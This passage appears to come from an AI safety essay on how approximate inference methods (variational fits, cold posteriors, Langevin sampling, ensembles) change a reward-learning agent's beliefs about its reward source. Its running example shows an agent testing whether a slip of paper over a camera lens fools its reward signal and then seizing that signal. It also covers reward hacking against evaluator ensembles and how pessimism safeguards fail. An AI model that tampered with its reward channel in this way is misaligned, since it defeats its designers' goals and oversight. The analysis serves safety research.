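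Another remedy is to require a more accurate approximation. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2024) confirms that limiting one α-divergence isn't enough, and proves that limiting two different ones preserves the growth rate of the usual regret bound, with larger constants. KL divergence illustrates why the second limit helps. A reverse KL limit of 0.11 nats lets the approximation give the signal hypothesis zero probability. If the forward KL must also stay below 0.1 nats, the approximation has to give that hypothesis at least 1.7%, just above the 1.5% at which testing becomes worthwhile.

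### Keeping the weight and losing the connection

A program that minimizes the forward KL won't drop a hypothesis, but a factorized form can still make the test worthless. Suppose the agent is unsure of the reward for holding up the paper and the reward per step for seizing the signal. It gives probability 0.1 to both being 1, and probability 0.9 to their being 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. The best factorized fit under the forward KL gives each reward its correct probabilities but treats the two as independent, so learning one doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the other.

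An engineer who inspected this approximation would find a 10% chance that the paper yields 1 and a 10% chance that seizing does, as in the true posterior. But when the planner simulates a reward of 1 from the paper, it still expects only 0.28 per step from seizing, so it plans to go back to work. Like the blended predictor, it values testing first at 79.75, against 80 for working throughout. The forward KL of this approximation is 0.325 nats (0.47 bits), which equals the information the paper would have provided.

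The agent may not stay at work. If the approximation treats the slip of paper as independent of the reward for seizing, but still treats that reward as one unknown number, the agent can learn the number by seizing for a single step. If it can undo the seizure, this plan is worth 81.46, and the agent skips the paper and goes straight to the camera. It stays at work only if the approximation also treats the reward at each step as independent of earlier rewards.

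If the paper went up by accident, an agent that refits from the full record would recover the connection between the paper and seizing, while an agent that updates its stored approximation would change only its belief about paper.

Factorizing can also create confidence that the data don't support. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a linear model whose two inputs are always equal in the training data. A box and a working camera produce data of this form. Suppose u and v can now take any value, with normal priors of variance 1, and the agent sees 1,000 rewards with both inputs at 1 and noise of variance 1. The data determine u + v very precisely but contain no information about u − v, so the exact posterior leaves the variance of u − v at 2. By the paper's formula, the best factorized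 approximation reduces it to 0.002.

Suppose a paper marked 1 now covers the lens while the box shows 0.4. The agent's prediction of the reward has a standard deviation of 0.42 under the exact posterior but 0.03 under the approximation, so with the approximation the agent would think it knew the test's result almost exactly. Its central estimate would still match its prior, since the approximation gets the averages right. A thousand uninformative steps would have turned a prior that leaned towards the world-state hypothesis into near certainty.

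For familiar inputs, the approximation errs in the opposite direction. In this example, it doubles the variance of predictions about normal operation. Odgers and colleagues prove, as their main result, that a factorized approximation to such a linear model is on average at least as uncertain as the exact posterior when test inputs are distributed like the training data. Anyone who checked the agent against ordinary data would conclude that it was too cautious.

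### Cold posteriors

Researchers who find a network too uncertain often sharpen its posterior by raising every probability to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the posterior unchanged, and lower temperatures favour whatever was already probable. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are squared, so 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, and after rescaling the signal hypothesis has about 1.2%. An agent that would have run a test when that hypothesis had 10% now works without testing. In the 100-step example, any temperature below about 0.52 has this effect.

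Sharpening protects the designers only if the signal hypothesis starts out less probable than its rival. If it starts at p = 0.6, squaring both probabilities and renormalizing raises it to 69%. As the temperature approaches zero, the agent comes to keep only its most probable model, and it seizes without testing.

*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) gave the practice its name. It reported that deep networks predict poorly with the posterior at T = 1 and much better with a "cold" posterior, at T below 1. This was surprising because the exact posterior gives the best average predictions if the prior and the assumptions about the data are right. Proposed explanations since then include unsuitable priors, wrong assumptions about noise in the labels, artificially enlarged datasets and inaccurate inference. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*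 (2024) argues that wrong assumptions produce the effect only when the resulting posterior fits the data too loosely, and that a cold posterior is a proper Bayesian posterior for a different prior and a different model of the data. In the example of the box and the camera, squaring odds of 9 to 1 gives 81 to 1, which an exact agent would also reach if its prior odds against the signal hypothesis were nine times higher.

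In the most recent comparison, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) tested seven approximate methods with several simple families of priors on three image datasets, at temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The choice of prior made little difference, and the inference method mattered more. Cooling helped mean-field variational methods a great deal and helped methods based on several interacting networks much less. Because they tested few priors and could do only limited tuning, they don't conclude that priors are unimportant. They advise practitioners to choose the inference method first and then tune the temperature on validation data.

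That advice has a side effect for an agent with rival hypotheses about reward. Odgers and colleagues find that cooling brings a factorized approximation closer to the exact posterior on data that resemble the training data, as validation data normally do, but that warming brings it closer on unfamiliar inputs. In the linear example with the box and the camera, the right temperature is 0.5 for predicting normal operation and about 156 for predicting the slip of paper. An engineer who tuned the temperature on normal operation would make the agent's false confidence about the paper slightly worse.

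Cooling a distribution over a network's parameters is also more complicated than squaring two weights, because the width of a peak matters as well as its weight. If the signal hypothesis had its 10% in a region 81 times smaller than its rival's, with a peak of the same shape, squaring the density would give the two equal weight. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) describes the zero-temperature limit as a set of points at the posterior's peaks. Strictly, all the weight goes to the highest peak, though a program that starts its search from several places may still find several peaks.

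In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) tested a Bayesian version of deep Q-learning, a method in which a network learns the long-term value of each action. Lower temperatures raised scores on a set of small video games, including the one on which they had tuned the agent at T = 1, though one might expect cooling to hurt agents that need to explore. Even on Deep Sea, a task designed to test exploration, a set of separately optimized networks beat the posterior at T = 1. They attribute the posterior's weaker results at T = 1 to bad assumptions, and better priors improved their agents. These posteriors concern the values of actions and contain no explicit hypotheses about a camera, but the result shows that developers may have a reason to cool an agent's beliefs even when exploration matters.

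Theorists of Thompson sampling recommend the reverse. Jaiswal and colleagues explain that the standard proofs for problems with many dimensions need a flattened posterior, because otherwise the agent becomes confident too quickly and rarely draws an optimistic model. They raise the probability of the data to a power below 1 and leave the prior unchanged. In the example of the box and the camera, normal operation is equally probable on both hypotheses, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 whatever the power. The adjustment makes a difference only after a glitch. At a power of one half, a glitch that is nine times as probable under the signal hypothesis counts as only three times as probable, so the agent needs two glitches instead of one to reach even odds.

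### Sampling by random walk

Langevin sampling takes a random walk through the possible parameter values instead of fitting a simplified distribution. Each step combines a small move towards higher posterior probability with some random noise. If the walk is long enough and the steps are small enough, the program visits each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability, but a short walk gives only an approximate sample.

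*On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) examines how accurate the samples have to be. In its counterexample, one arm has an average reward of 1 and the other has an average reward of 0. The approximation mixes the correct posterior for the worse arm with a small weight on the hypothesis that its average reward is 2. Each time the agent draws that hypothesis, it picks the wrong arm. If the weight stays at 5%, the agent makes about 500 mistakes in 10,000 steps. If the weight falls as 1/√t, it makes about 200, and if it falls as 1/t, about 10. The approximation error must therefore shrink as data accumulate, and roughly in proportion to 1/t for the best possible regret.

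Their algorithm achieves this with the same amount of computation each round. It begins each walk where the previous one ended and takes smaller steps as data come in. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the algorithm further by making a single update for each new reward, without needing to store old ones. The paper proves a worst-case regret bound close to the best possible.

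Both guarantees assume log-concavity, which implies that the distribution has a single peak. The world-state and signal hypotheses form two peaks, separated by a region of very improbable models. Sheng and colleagues note that a Langevin walk can take exponentially long to cross such a region. A walk that began near the world-state hypothesis could stay there for as long as the agent runs, and the agent would behave as if it had dropped the alternative. If the walk eventually became accurate, it would spend a tenth of its time at the signal hypothesis, because the exact posterior on that hypothesis stays at 10% throughout normal operation. Better sampling would then bring back the agent's attempts to seize the signal.

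### Preferences fixed as expectations

Active inference, a theory of behaviour that began in neuroscience, uses variational methods to choose actions as well as to form beliefs. The agent acts to make its observations match its expectations, and its preferences usually take the form of a prior over observations. The agent keeps this prior fixed while updating its beliefs about the world, because otherwise it would come to prefer whatever it observed most often.

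Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) show in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* that active inference plans with the usual variational objective plus specific corrections for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. These corrections give the agent a reason to gather information. Other methods that treat planning as inference make different corrections, but only the full set worked well in all three grid worlds tested, which had different kinds of uncertainty. Whether a variational planner values a test therefore depends on the objective its designers choose, as well as on how accurately it represents its beliefs.

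Gathering information does little to help the agent choose between the two reward hypotheses if its designers have already chosen one through the preferences they gave it. Suppose they give the agent a fixed expectation that the camera will read 1. Covering the lens meets that expectation just as well as improving the world does, and usually takes less effort. The agent might test whether a slip of paper fools the camera, but it is already certain that the reading is what it wants. In the 100-step example, this amounts to the designers setting p to 1.

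They could instead define the preference over the number on the box, treating it as a hidden fact and the camera reading as evidence. That agent would have a reason to keep the lens clear. It would also need a model that distinguishes the number on the box from the camera reading, and it couldn't learn that distinction from a thousand steps of normal operation. An agent that remained unsure which of the two it should care about would need a distribution over preferences that it could update on evidence, which a fixed prior over observations doesn't provide.

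## Ensembles of models

An ensemble consists of several models, called members, and the differences between their predictions represent the agent's uncertainty. If one of ten members predicts that reward follows the camera reading and the other nine predict that it follows the number on the box, the ensemble in effect gives the signal hypothesis a probability of 10%. Each member is a complete model, so the ensemble also keeps the connection between the slip of paper and the reward for seizing, which a factorized approximation can lose. But an ensemble can represent only the hypotheses that its members encode.

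### Members drawn independently

In the best case, each ensemble member is an independent draw from the exact posterior. If the signal hypothesis has posterior probability p = 0.1, each member misses it with probability 0.9, so all n members miss it with probability 0.9^n.

| Members | Chance that no member holds the signal hypothesis, at p = 10% | Chance that at least one member holds it, at p = 1% |
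|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 39% |

An agent with an ensemble of five models is more likely than not to lose a hypothesis that an exact agent would test immediately. The ensemble needs 29 models to bring the chance of losing it below 5%.

The last column shows the opposite error. At p = 1%, the exact agent in the 100-step example works throughout, because the test is worthwhile only when p is above 1.5%. In an ensemble of ten, a single member with the signal hypothesis counts for 10%, and a planner that treats this share as its belief will run the test. One such member exceeds the threshold in any ensemble of up to 67. The mistake reduces the agent's expected reward by only about 0.1 points, but if the signal hypothesis is true, the designers lose the agent's work.

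### Ensemble sampling

*Ensemble Sampling* (Lu and Van Roy, 2017) uses an ensemble of models to approximate Thompson sampling with less computation. The algorithm draws the models from the prior. At each step, it picks one at random, takes the action that looks best under that model, and updates all the models on the resulting reward. It adds a different random error to each model's copy of the reward so that the models stay as varied as the evidence allows.

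In a linear problem, where reward is a weighted sum of an action's known features plus noise, this procedure produces exact, independent posterior draws if the sequence of actions is fixed in advance. An agent that uses the ensemble members to choose its actions breaks this condition, because the members then influence the data used to update them.

Lu and Van Roy offered a proof that the damage is small and that the ensemble needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of steps. *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022) reports a mistake in the last step of that proof, which compares ensemble sampling with Thompson sampling. Phan and colleagues had used the same argument to apply their forced-exploration result to ensembles, so their example has the same mistake. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) presents what it calls the first useful and rigorous analysis of the linear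 case, and concludes that small ensembles suffice.

Even the original bound would have required far more than ten ensemble members. For four actions, 100 steps and a tolerated loss per step of a tenth of the gap between the best and worst actions, it requires about 23,000.

A Thompson sampler makes a fresh draw from the two reward hypotheses each time, so it eventually draws the signal hypothesis. Ensemble sampling keeps choosing among the same ten members. Normal operation provides no evidence about which hypothesis is right, so if none of the ten starts with the signal hypothesis, which happens 35% of the time, the agent can run for a million steps without trying it.

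### Random priors that training cannot remove

Neural networks have no convenient posterior to sample from. A common substitute is the bootstrap, in which each member of the ensemble trains on a different random resampling of the data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this method has no source of uncertainty apart from the data. For example, if an agent has never received any reward, every member may learn to predict zero everywhere, even in places the agent has never visited.

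Osband and colleagues give each member of the ensemble a second network with random weights that training never changes. The member's prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs, and training adjusts the first network until the sum fits the data. The members then agree where there are data, and the fixed networks help keep their predictions different elsewhere. For linear models with normally distributed noise and priors, Osband and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure yields exact posterior samples.

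In the linear example with the box and the camera, 1,000 steps of normal operation fix u + v, the sum of the weights on the box and the camera reading, at about 1, but do not determine how that sum is split between the two weights.

Suppose one member's random prior starts at u = 0.9 and v = −0.3. Training adds 0.2 to each, which gives 1.1 and −0.1. A second member starts at u = −0.5 and v = 0.7 and ends at −0.1 and 1.1. If a paper marked 1 then covers the lens while the box shows 0.4, the first member predicts a reward of 0.34 and the second predicts 1.06. Across many members with priors of variance 1, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.42, the same as under the exact posterior.

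If training instead pulls every member's coefficients towards zero, the members settle near u = 0.5 and v = 0.5. They predict about 0.7 for the covered lens, with a spread of only 0.02 from the noise. This small spread makes the ensemble look confident, even though it has no data on that situation.

*Bootstrapped model learning and error correction for planning with uncertainty* (2020) notes that random starting weights can act as an informal prior. But those weights also affect how well a network trains, and penalties that keep weights small can erase the differences between ensemble members. Using a separate fixed network as the prior avoids both problems. That network also determines which hypotheses the members hold, so designers who choose its form only to make exploration work may unintentionally set the agent's belief in the signal hypothesis.

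Osband and colleagues identify another way an agent can lose uncertainty, which matters for tests that need preparation. Suppose that walking to the camera brings no reward itself but leads to a position from which seizing might be worth a great deal or very little. A standard method trains the estimated value of the walk towards the estimated value of that position. If it treats the two estimates as independent, the squared-error loss drives the walk's estimate towards the average of the position's estimate. The agent would then be unsure about the value of seizing but sure about the value of walking to the camera.

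Each member of the agent's ensemble trains on its own value estimates for later steps, so a member that predicts a high reward from seizing also assigns a high value to the walk. The agent follows one member for a whole episode, so it has time to fetch paper, write on it and carry it to the lens.

Dropout imitates an ensemble with less computation by randomly switching off parts of a single network to produce varied predictions. Osband and colleagues prove that with a fixed dropout rate, the spread of these predictions doesn't depend on how often the data repeat, so an agent that had seen a result once would be exactly as uncertain as one that had seen it a thousand times.

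### Why trained members resemble one another

The calculation for independent draws assumes that a hypothesis with a 10% posterior probability turns up in about a tenth of the members. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because members usually share their data, architecture and training method, so they tend to find the same easy solution.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues that closely resembles the box and the camera. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, always a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photographs left their predictions unchanged. Using larger networks, several kinds of regularization or ensembles made no difference.

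When neither input is much simpler than the other, members can instead all learn the same mixture of the two, so that no member represents either hypothesis alone. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) independently trained models on a small task with three informative inputs, and all the models used a roughly equal mix of the three. The linear members that settled at 0.5 and 0.5 did the same.

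To see how much this resemblance matters, suppose that half the time all the members copy a single draw from the posterior, and the other half they are independent draws. If the signal hypothesis has posterior probability p = 0.1, an ensemble of 50 then has a 45% chance of containing no member that holds it, compared with 0.5% if the members were always independent. There is also a 5% chance that every member holds it, in which case the agent is certain of it and has no reason to test before it seizes.

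Separate training does sometimes produce real variety among models. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) found that averaging two image models' scores could correctly classify pictures that both models got wrong. In the paper's example, a dog with brown fur stands on grass. One model scores dog, cow and camel at 0.4, 0.6 and 0 because it associates grass with cows. The other scores them at 0.4, 0 and 0.6 because it associates brown fur with camels. The average is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which correctly favours the dog.

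Averaging an ensemble's predictions reduces an error only if the members make different errors. Suppose one member equates reward with the camera reading, another with the number on the wire, and another with the value in a memory cell. Only the last predicts a gain from rewriting the memory cell, so averaging cuts the predicted gain to one-third. But all three predict a reward of 1 when a paper marked 1 covers the lens, so the average is also 1.

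### Evidence from reward models

Most measurements of shared error in ensembles come from reward models, which are networks trained on human comparisons to score a language model's answers. Developers use the scores to train the language model or to choose among its answers. An answer can score well because of a flaw in one reward model, and developers hope that the other models in an ensemble will not share the flaw.

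In an early test, *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues separated two sources of variety among reward models, pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained a network five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each result five times on the same preference data, also with different seeds. The 25 reward models had almost identical accuracy on data similar to their training data. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time on the summarization and dialogue tasks.

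For one summarization task, Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of many candidate summaries, then measured how often a larger reward model scored that summary above one from the original model. The rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with five that differed in pretraining.

All members of the ensemble shared some flaws. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue model against the ensemble, about 50% of its answers came to be lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length in one task and left out numbers in another. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from their training data. The slip of paper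 is similarly far from an agent's training data.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) study a language model optimized against the average of n reward models, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The reward models are drawn independently from one training process. They prove that as n grows, the language model's true reward approaches the level it would reach with the training process's mean reward model, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A large ensemble therefore corrects for errors specific to individual reward models, but not for a bias they all share from the training process. The experiments concern other parts of the paper and don't measure the size of that bias.

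Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement among members can reveal. They split each evaluator's error into a part that all the evaluators share and a part of its own. Averaging reduces the separate parts and leaves the shared part whole, while disagreement measures only the separate parts. If J evaluators have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

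effective number = J ÷ (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators. The 50 members that copy a single draw half the time have a correlation of 0.5, so they count as just under two.

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four evaluators had an effective number of about 1.5. By the formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.56, so even an unlimited number of similar evaluators would count as only 1.8 independent ones. The true effective number may be somewhat higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned evaluator, and they show that noise in such a reference can't be distinguished from an error that all the members share.

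They also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the evaluators share. Adding any pattern of extra points to the true quality of the answers and subtracting it from every evaluator's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so nobody can tell the two situations apart without outside evidence. The argument has the same form as the theorem of Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards.

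Ensembles still help in practice. In a test on 120 mathematics problems with 32 candidate answers each, an ensemble of five evaluators chose correct answers slightly more often than single evaluators did, and overstated the quality of its choices much less. None of the more elaborate weightings chose better answers than the plain average. The model that wrote the answers was weak, and only 3% of its answers were correct, so the comparison provides little evidence about stronger systems.

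All these studies concern learned models that score outputs. None examines an agent's beliefs about where its reward comes from, and a reward model has no channel it could seize. The effective number of 1.5 therefore doesn't measure how many independent estimates an ensemble of world models would contain. The algebra of shared errors still applies, because it holds for any set of numerical estimates. If every world model in the ensemble assumes the world-state hypothesis, they all predict the same reward for the slip of paper, and their agreement is no evidence that the prediction is right.

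The comparison between pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds probably also applies to ensembles of agents. Agents built on one pretrained world model would resemble the five reward models that differed only in fine-tuning, and pretraining a separate large model for each agent is expensive.

### Forcing the members apart

Some methods train the members to differ from one another. Lee and colleagues propose a network with a shared body and several output layers, called heads, each of which acts as a member. Their method needs labelled data in which two features occur together, and unlabelled data in which they sometimes occur separately. In their example, the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, and the unlabelled pictures include a cow in the desert.

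Training minimizes a sum of three terms:

error on the labelled data + λ₁ × mutual information between heads + λ₂ × departure from expected label frequencies

The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms, which the program computes on the unlabelled data. Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. With two equally common labels, two heads that always agree share one bit, and so do two heads that always disagree, because either answer determines the other. Heads whose answers are independent share none. Minimizing mutual information therefore pushes the heads towards different features, whereas rewarding disagreement could produce a second head that reverses the first. The last term stops a head from giving the same label to everything.

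Once the heads differ, the program requests the true labels of the pictures on which they disagree most and keeps the head that gets the most right.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs in which every waterbird in the training set appeared over water and every landbird over land. They measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background had the lowest score. An ordinary ensemble of two reached 34.8%, and using the same labels to choose the better of its two members raised this only to 36.0%. Two heads trained to differ reached 82.4%. On the paired digits and photographs, where the task was to recognize the vehicle, ordinary methods did no better than guessing, while the new method exceeded 75%. A single well-chosen label was enough to identify the right head.

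For the box and the camera, the labelled data would be the record of normal operation, and the unlabelled data would be pictures of the equipment with objects in front of the lens. One head could learn to predict reward from the box and the other from the camera reading. The most informative label would then be the reward given while a paper marked 1 covers the lens, which is the result of the agent's own test. If that label comes from the real reward channel, it selects the signal hypothesis. If the designers instead type in the answer they want, the agent can extend the signal hypothesis to include their keyboard, as Cohen said of the button.

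Diversity can therefore bring back a minority hypothesis that ordinary training had dropped. This removes the agent's false confidence in its predictions about the camera, but it also gives the agent a reason to test. An agent whose members had all settled on the world-state hypothesis would have kept working, but after diversification it has something to gain from the slip-of-paper test. If the members had all settled on the signal hypothesis, diversification would give the agent a reason to check before seizing, which is a modest improvement for the designers if a test is easier to notice than a sudden seizure.

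The heads are also no longer posterior draws. Two equally weighted heads give the signal hypothesis a 50% share whether its exact probability is 10% or 1%. In the 100-step example, a planner that looks ahead would run the test in both cases, although the test isn't worth running at 1%. A planner that merges the two heads into one forecast would immediately split its effort between the camera and the task, expecting this to be worth 82.5. At an exact probability of 10%, splitting is worth 72.5, compared with 80 for working on the task. Designers could weight the heads unequally, but both fit the record of normal operation equally well, so the weights would have to come from a prior.

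### When diversification fails

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that these methods depend heavily on the unlabelled data. The method of Lee and colleagues worked best when the two features agreed in half of the unlabelled examples. A rival method, D-BAT, which rewards disagreement, worked best when the features never agreed. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy on other mixtures. When the features agreed in all the unlabelled examples, both methods did no better than guessing, because nothing in that data distinguishes the two features.

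An agent's stock of unlabelled footage may be close to that last case. If the camera has never malfunctioned and nothing has ever blocked it, more footage of the same equipment does not help. The designers would have to stage or simulate blocked cameras, which would give the agent examples of how to block one.

The choice of network mattered almost as much as the data. Replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best reduced accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and no combination was best on both datasets tested. Benoit and colleagues reversed the ranking of two architectures by changing only the unlabelled data. A simple network scored 89% and a more complex one 57% with one unlabelled set, but they scored 55% and 77% with another.

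Accuracy stayed level or fell when Benoit and colleagues increased the number of hypotheses from two to five, and the method of Lee and colleagues did even worse with 64. Benoit and colleagues also prove that a set of hypotheses can be as diverse as the method requires, and nearly twice as numerous as the test examples, without containing one that beats guessing. Flexible networks can differ on unfamiliar cases in an enormous number of ways, only a few of which correspond to a sensible second explanation.

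Yunis tried to avoid using unlabelled data. After training one network on the paired digits and photographs, he recorded the strongest directions in each of its weight matrices and barred the next network from using them. After several rounds, the networks began to rely on the photographs. Swapping the vehicles in the photographs made no difference to the predictions at first, but by the later rounds it caused errors on more than 60% of images.

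This method would fail in the linear example with the box and the camera. The first model settles at u = 0.5 and v = 0.5, so it uses the sum of the two numbers. Barring the use of that sum leaves only the difference between the numbers, which is zero at every step of normal operation, so it can't predict anything. The method recovers a second explanation when the first model relied on only one of the two inputs, as it did with the digits.

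The method also stopped helping on larger image networks, apparently because networks with different weights could still compute much the same thing. Yunis then penalized each new network for representing images the same way as earlier ones. This raised accuracy on a new set of images to 35.7%, compared with 29.8% for an ordinary ensemble. In language modelling, he tried this penalty and several other ways to encourage diversity, but none clearly beat an ensemble whose members differed only in their random seeds. If advanced agents are developed from language models, developers may not yet have a reliable way to make ensemble members differ on purpose.

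### One forecast or ten separate ones

Suppose an ensemble of ten models contains both hypotheses in the right proportion, with nine members representing the world-state hypothesis and one representing the signal hypothesis. The agent's behaviour in the 100-step example then depends on how the planner combines the members.

An agent with an ensemble of ten models can average their predictions at each step and plan with the result as a single model. Alternatively, it can calculate each plan's total reward under each model, then average the ten totals.

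| Plan | Total under each of the nine world-state members | Total under the signal member | Average of the ten totals | Total from one averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Split | 70 | 95 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Seize | 20 | 100 | 28 | 28 |
| Test first | 79.7 | 100 | 81.73 | 79.75 |

Planning with separate ensemble members and planning with their averaged forecast agree on every plan except the test. When the planner keeps the members separate, the slip of paper gives a reward of 1 only in the signal member's future, where the agent goes on to seize. Averaging the members produces a blended predictor, which forecasts a reward of 0.55 from the paper and 0.28 per step from seizing, regardless of what the paper showed. As a result, an agent that keeps the ten members separate runs the test, while one that averages the same ten works instead.

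Separate forecasts preserve the value of the test only if the planner uses the same member throughout each imagined future. If it picks a new member at random for every imagined step, the paper's result no longer affects the rewards that follow, and the value of the test falls back to 79.75.

The plan must also be able to branch on what the agent observes. Some planners compare only fixed sequences of actions, such as "hold up the paper, then work for 99 steps" and "hold up the paper, then seize for 99 steps". Averaged over the ten members, the first is worth 79.75 and the second 28.27. Neither is worth more than working, even though the planner kept the members separate.

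An ensemble that votes also fails to choose the test. Each of the nine world-state members ranks working first, since under that hypothesis the paper only wastes a step. The signal member values seizing and testing equally, at 100. No member ranks the test first on its own, because the test is valuable only to a planner that considers both hypotheses at once. Ensemble sampling, which follows one member at a time, reaches for the camera whenever it picks the signal member, so it runs the test by accident, as the Thompson sampler does.

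Developers sometimes use the spread among members to direct exploration. *Bootstrapped model learning and error correction* describes planners that search more where the estimated values are most uncertain. Suppose the agent merges the ten forecasts but adds a bonus proportional to their standard deviation, which is 0 for working, 0.15 for the paper and 0.24 for seizing. If the next step must be one of these three, the agent prefers the paper to working once the bonus exceeds about 1.7 times the spread. Above 3 times, it chooses seizing instead. If all ten members represent the same hypothesis, the spread is zero and the bonus has no effect.

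As the ensemble grows, the average over its independent members converges on the blended forecast, under which the agent works at p = 0.1. If the planner instead keeps the members separate and allows for branching plans, going from ten members to fifty raises the chance that the agent runs the test from 65% to 99.5%.

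## Safeguards that depend on keeping both hypotheses

In many of the examples so far, an agent that lost the signal hypothesis kept working, and a better approximation gave it a reason to test. Several proposals for safe agents, however, need the better approximation because they rely on the agent's doubt about where its reward comes from. An agent that still takes the world-state hypothesis seriously has a reason not to cover the camera. An approximation that drops that hypothesis can remove the safeguard.

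### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter's agent ranks its world models by posterior probability and adds them to a set, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed fraction β. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any model in the set predicts, and it follows the policy whose lowest value is highest. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic". When β = 0, the set contains only the most probable model, so the agent plans with a point estimate.

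Suppose this agent faces the 100-step example with p = 0.6 and β = 0.95. The signal hypothesis covers only 60% of the posterior, so the set includes both hypotheses. In the worst case, working is worth 80, testing first 79.7, splitting 70 and seizing 20. The agent therefore works, whereas an agent that averaged over the same beliefs would test first.

Cohen and Hutter make this argument informally in an appendix to their paper. If the agent's set includes a benign model, in which reward reflects how satisfied the operators are, the agent values "wireheading" (taking over the keyboard or camera that supplies the reward) at no more than its value under that model. They don't consider the matter settled, and they hold reassuring arguments to a higher standard of rigour than worrying ones.

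The example shows one reason for their caution. Working beats testing by only 0.3, the amount lost by using the slip of paper if the world-state hypothesis is true. If using the paper lost nothing under that hypothesis, the two plans would tie at 80 and pessimism would not determine the choice.

The agent tolerates large errors in p. It works at any value from 5% to 95% because the set then contains both hypotheses. Below 5%, the set contains only the world-state hypothesis and the agent still works, so an approximation that drops the signal hypothesis does no harm here.

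The safeguard fails if an approximation gives the signal hypothesis too much probability. If p rises from 0.6 to 0.98, the signal hypothesis is the only one left in the set. The agent then values seizing and testing first equally, at 100, so it seizes if holding up the paper carries even a slight penalty. Cooling the posterior to a temperature of 0.1 would cause this error, as would an ensemble that contained only the signal hypothesis. Ten independent draws at p = 0.6 have a 0.6% chance of producing such an ensemble, but the chance is 30% if, half the time, all ten members copy a single draw.

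Genuine evidence has the same effect. A camera glitch of the kind described earlier is nine times as probable under the signal hypothesis as under its rival, so one glitch raises p from 0.6 to 0.93. A second raises it to 0.992, and an agent with β = 0.95 then seizes. Raising β to 0.999 delays this only until the third glitch. With just two models, pessimism postpones tampering until the evidence is strong enough.

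### The theorem on unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem gives stronger protection, and it holds even if the signal hypothesis is true. The theorem covers any event E that has not yet happened, such as someone covering the lens. If μ is the true environment, μ_E is a model that matches μ exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as μ_E is in the agent's set of models, the worst-case reward for any plan that causes E immediately is zero.

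The agent also has a mentor, a person or a trusted program that can choose an action for it. If every available plan has a worst case of zero, the agent hands the decision to the mentor. Otherwise it picks a plan that doesn't cause E. It also consults the mentor at random, more often when the mentor could earn much more according to a model drawn from the agent's posterior. Cohen and Hutter prove that these requests become vanishingly rare and that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would.

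No evidence can separate μ from μ_E before E happens, since they make the same predictions. Their relative weight therefore stays at its prior value, just as the odds between the box and the camera do in normal operation. If c is the prior weight of μ_E divided by that of μ, the theorem states that

probability that the agent never causes E for the first time ≥ 1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c × prior weight of μ)

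The theorem requires several conditions:

- The agent gives the true environment a positive prior weight.
- Its model class contains every model that a program can run within chosen limits on time and memory.
- A program can recognize E within similar limits.
- The true rewards never fall below some positive minimum.
- The agent's hypotheses about its mentor include the mentor's actual policy.

Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even think of it in advance. But the theorem no longer applies to an event once it has happened. If engineers cover the lens themselves to give an ensemble examples of a blocked camera, they create a precedent, and the lack of one is what would have restrained the agent.

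β may need to be extremely close to 100%. Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 1% and μ_E is a thousandth as probable. To guarantee a 99% chance that the agent never causes E, β must be 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting a mentor choose the actions for a period could raise the true model's weight before the agent takes over. If that weight rose to 50%, a β of 99.9995% would be enough.

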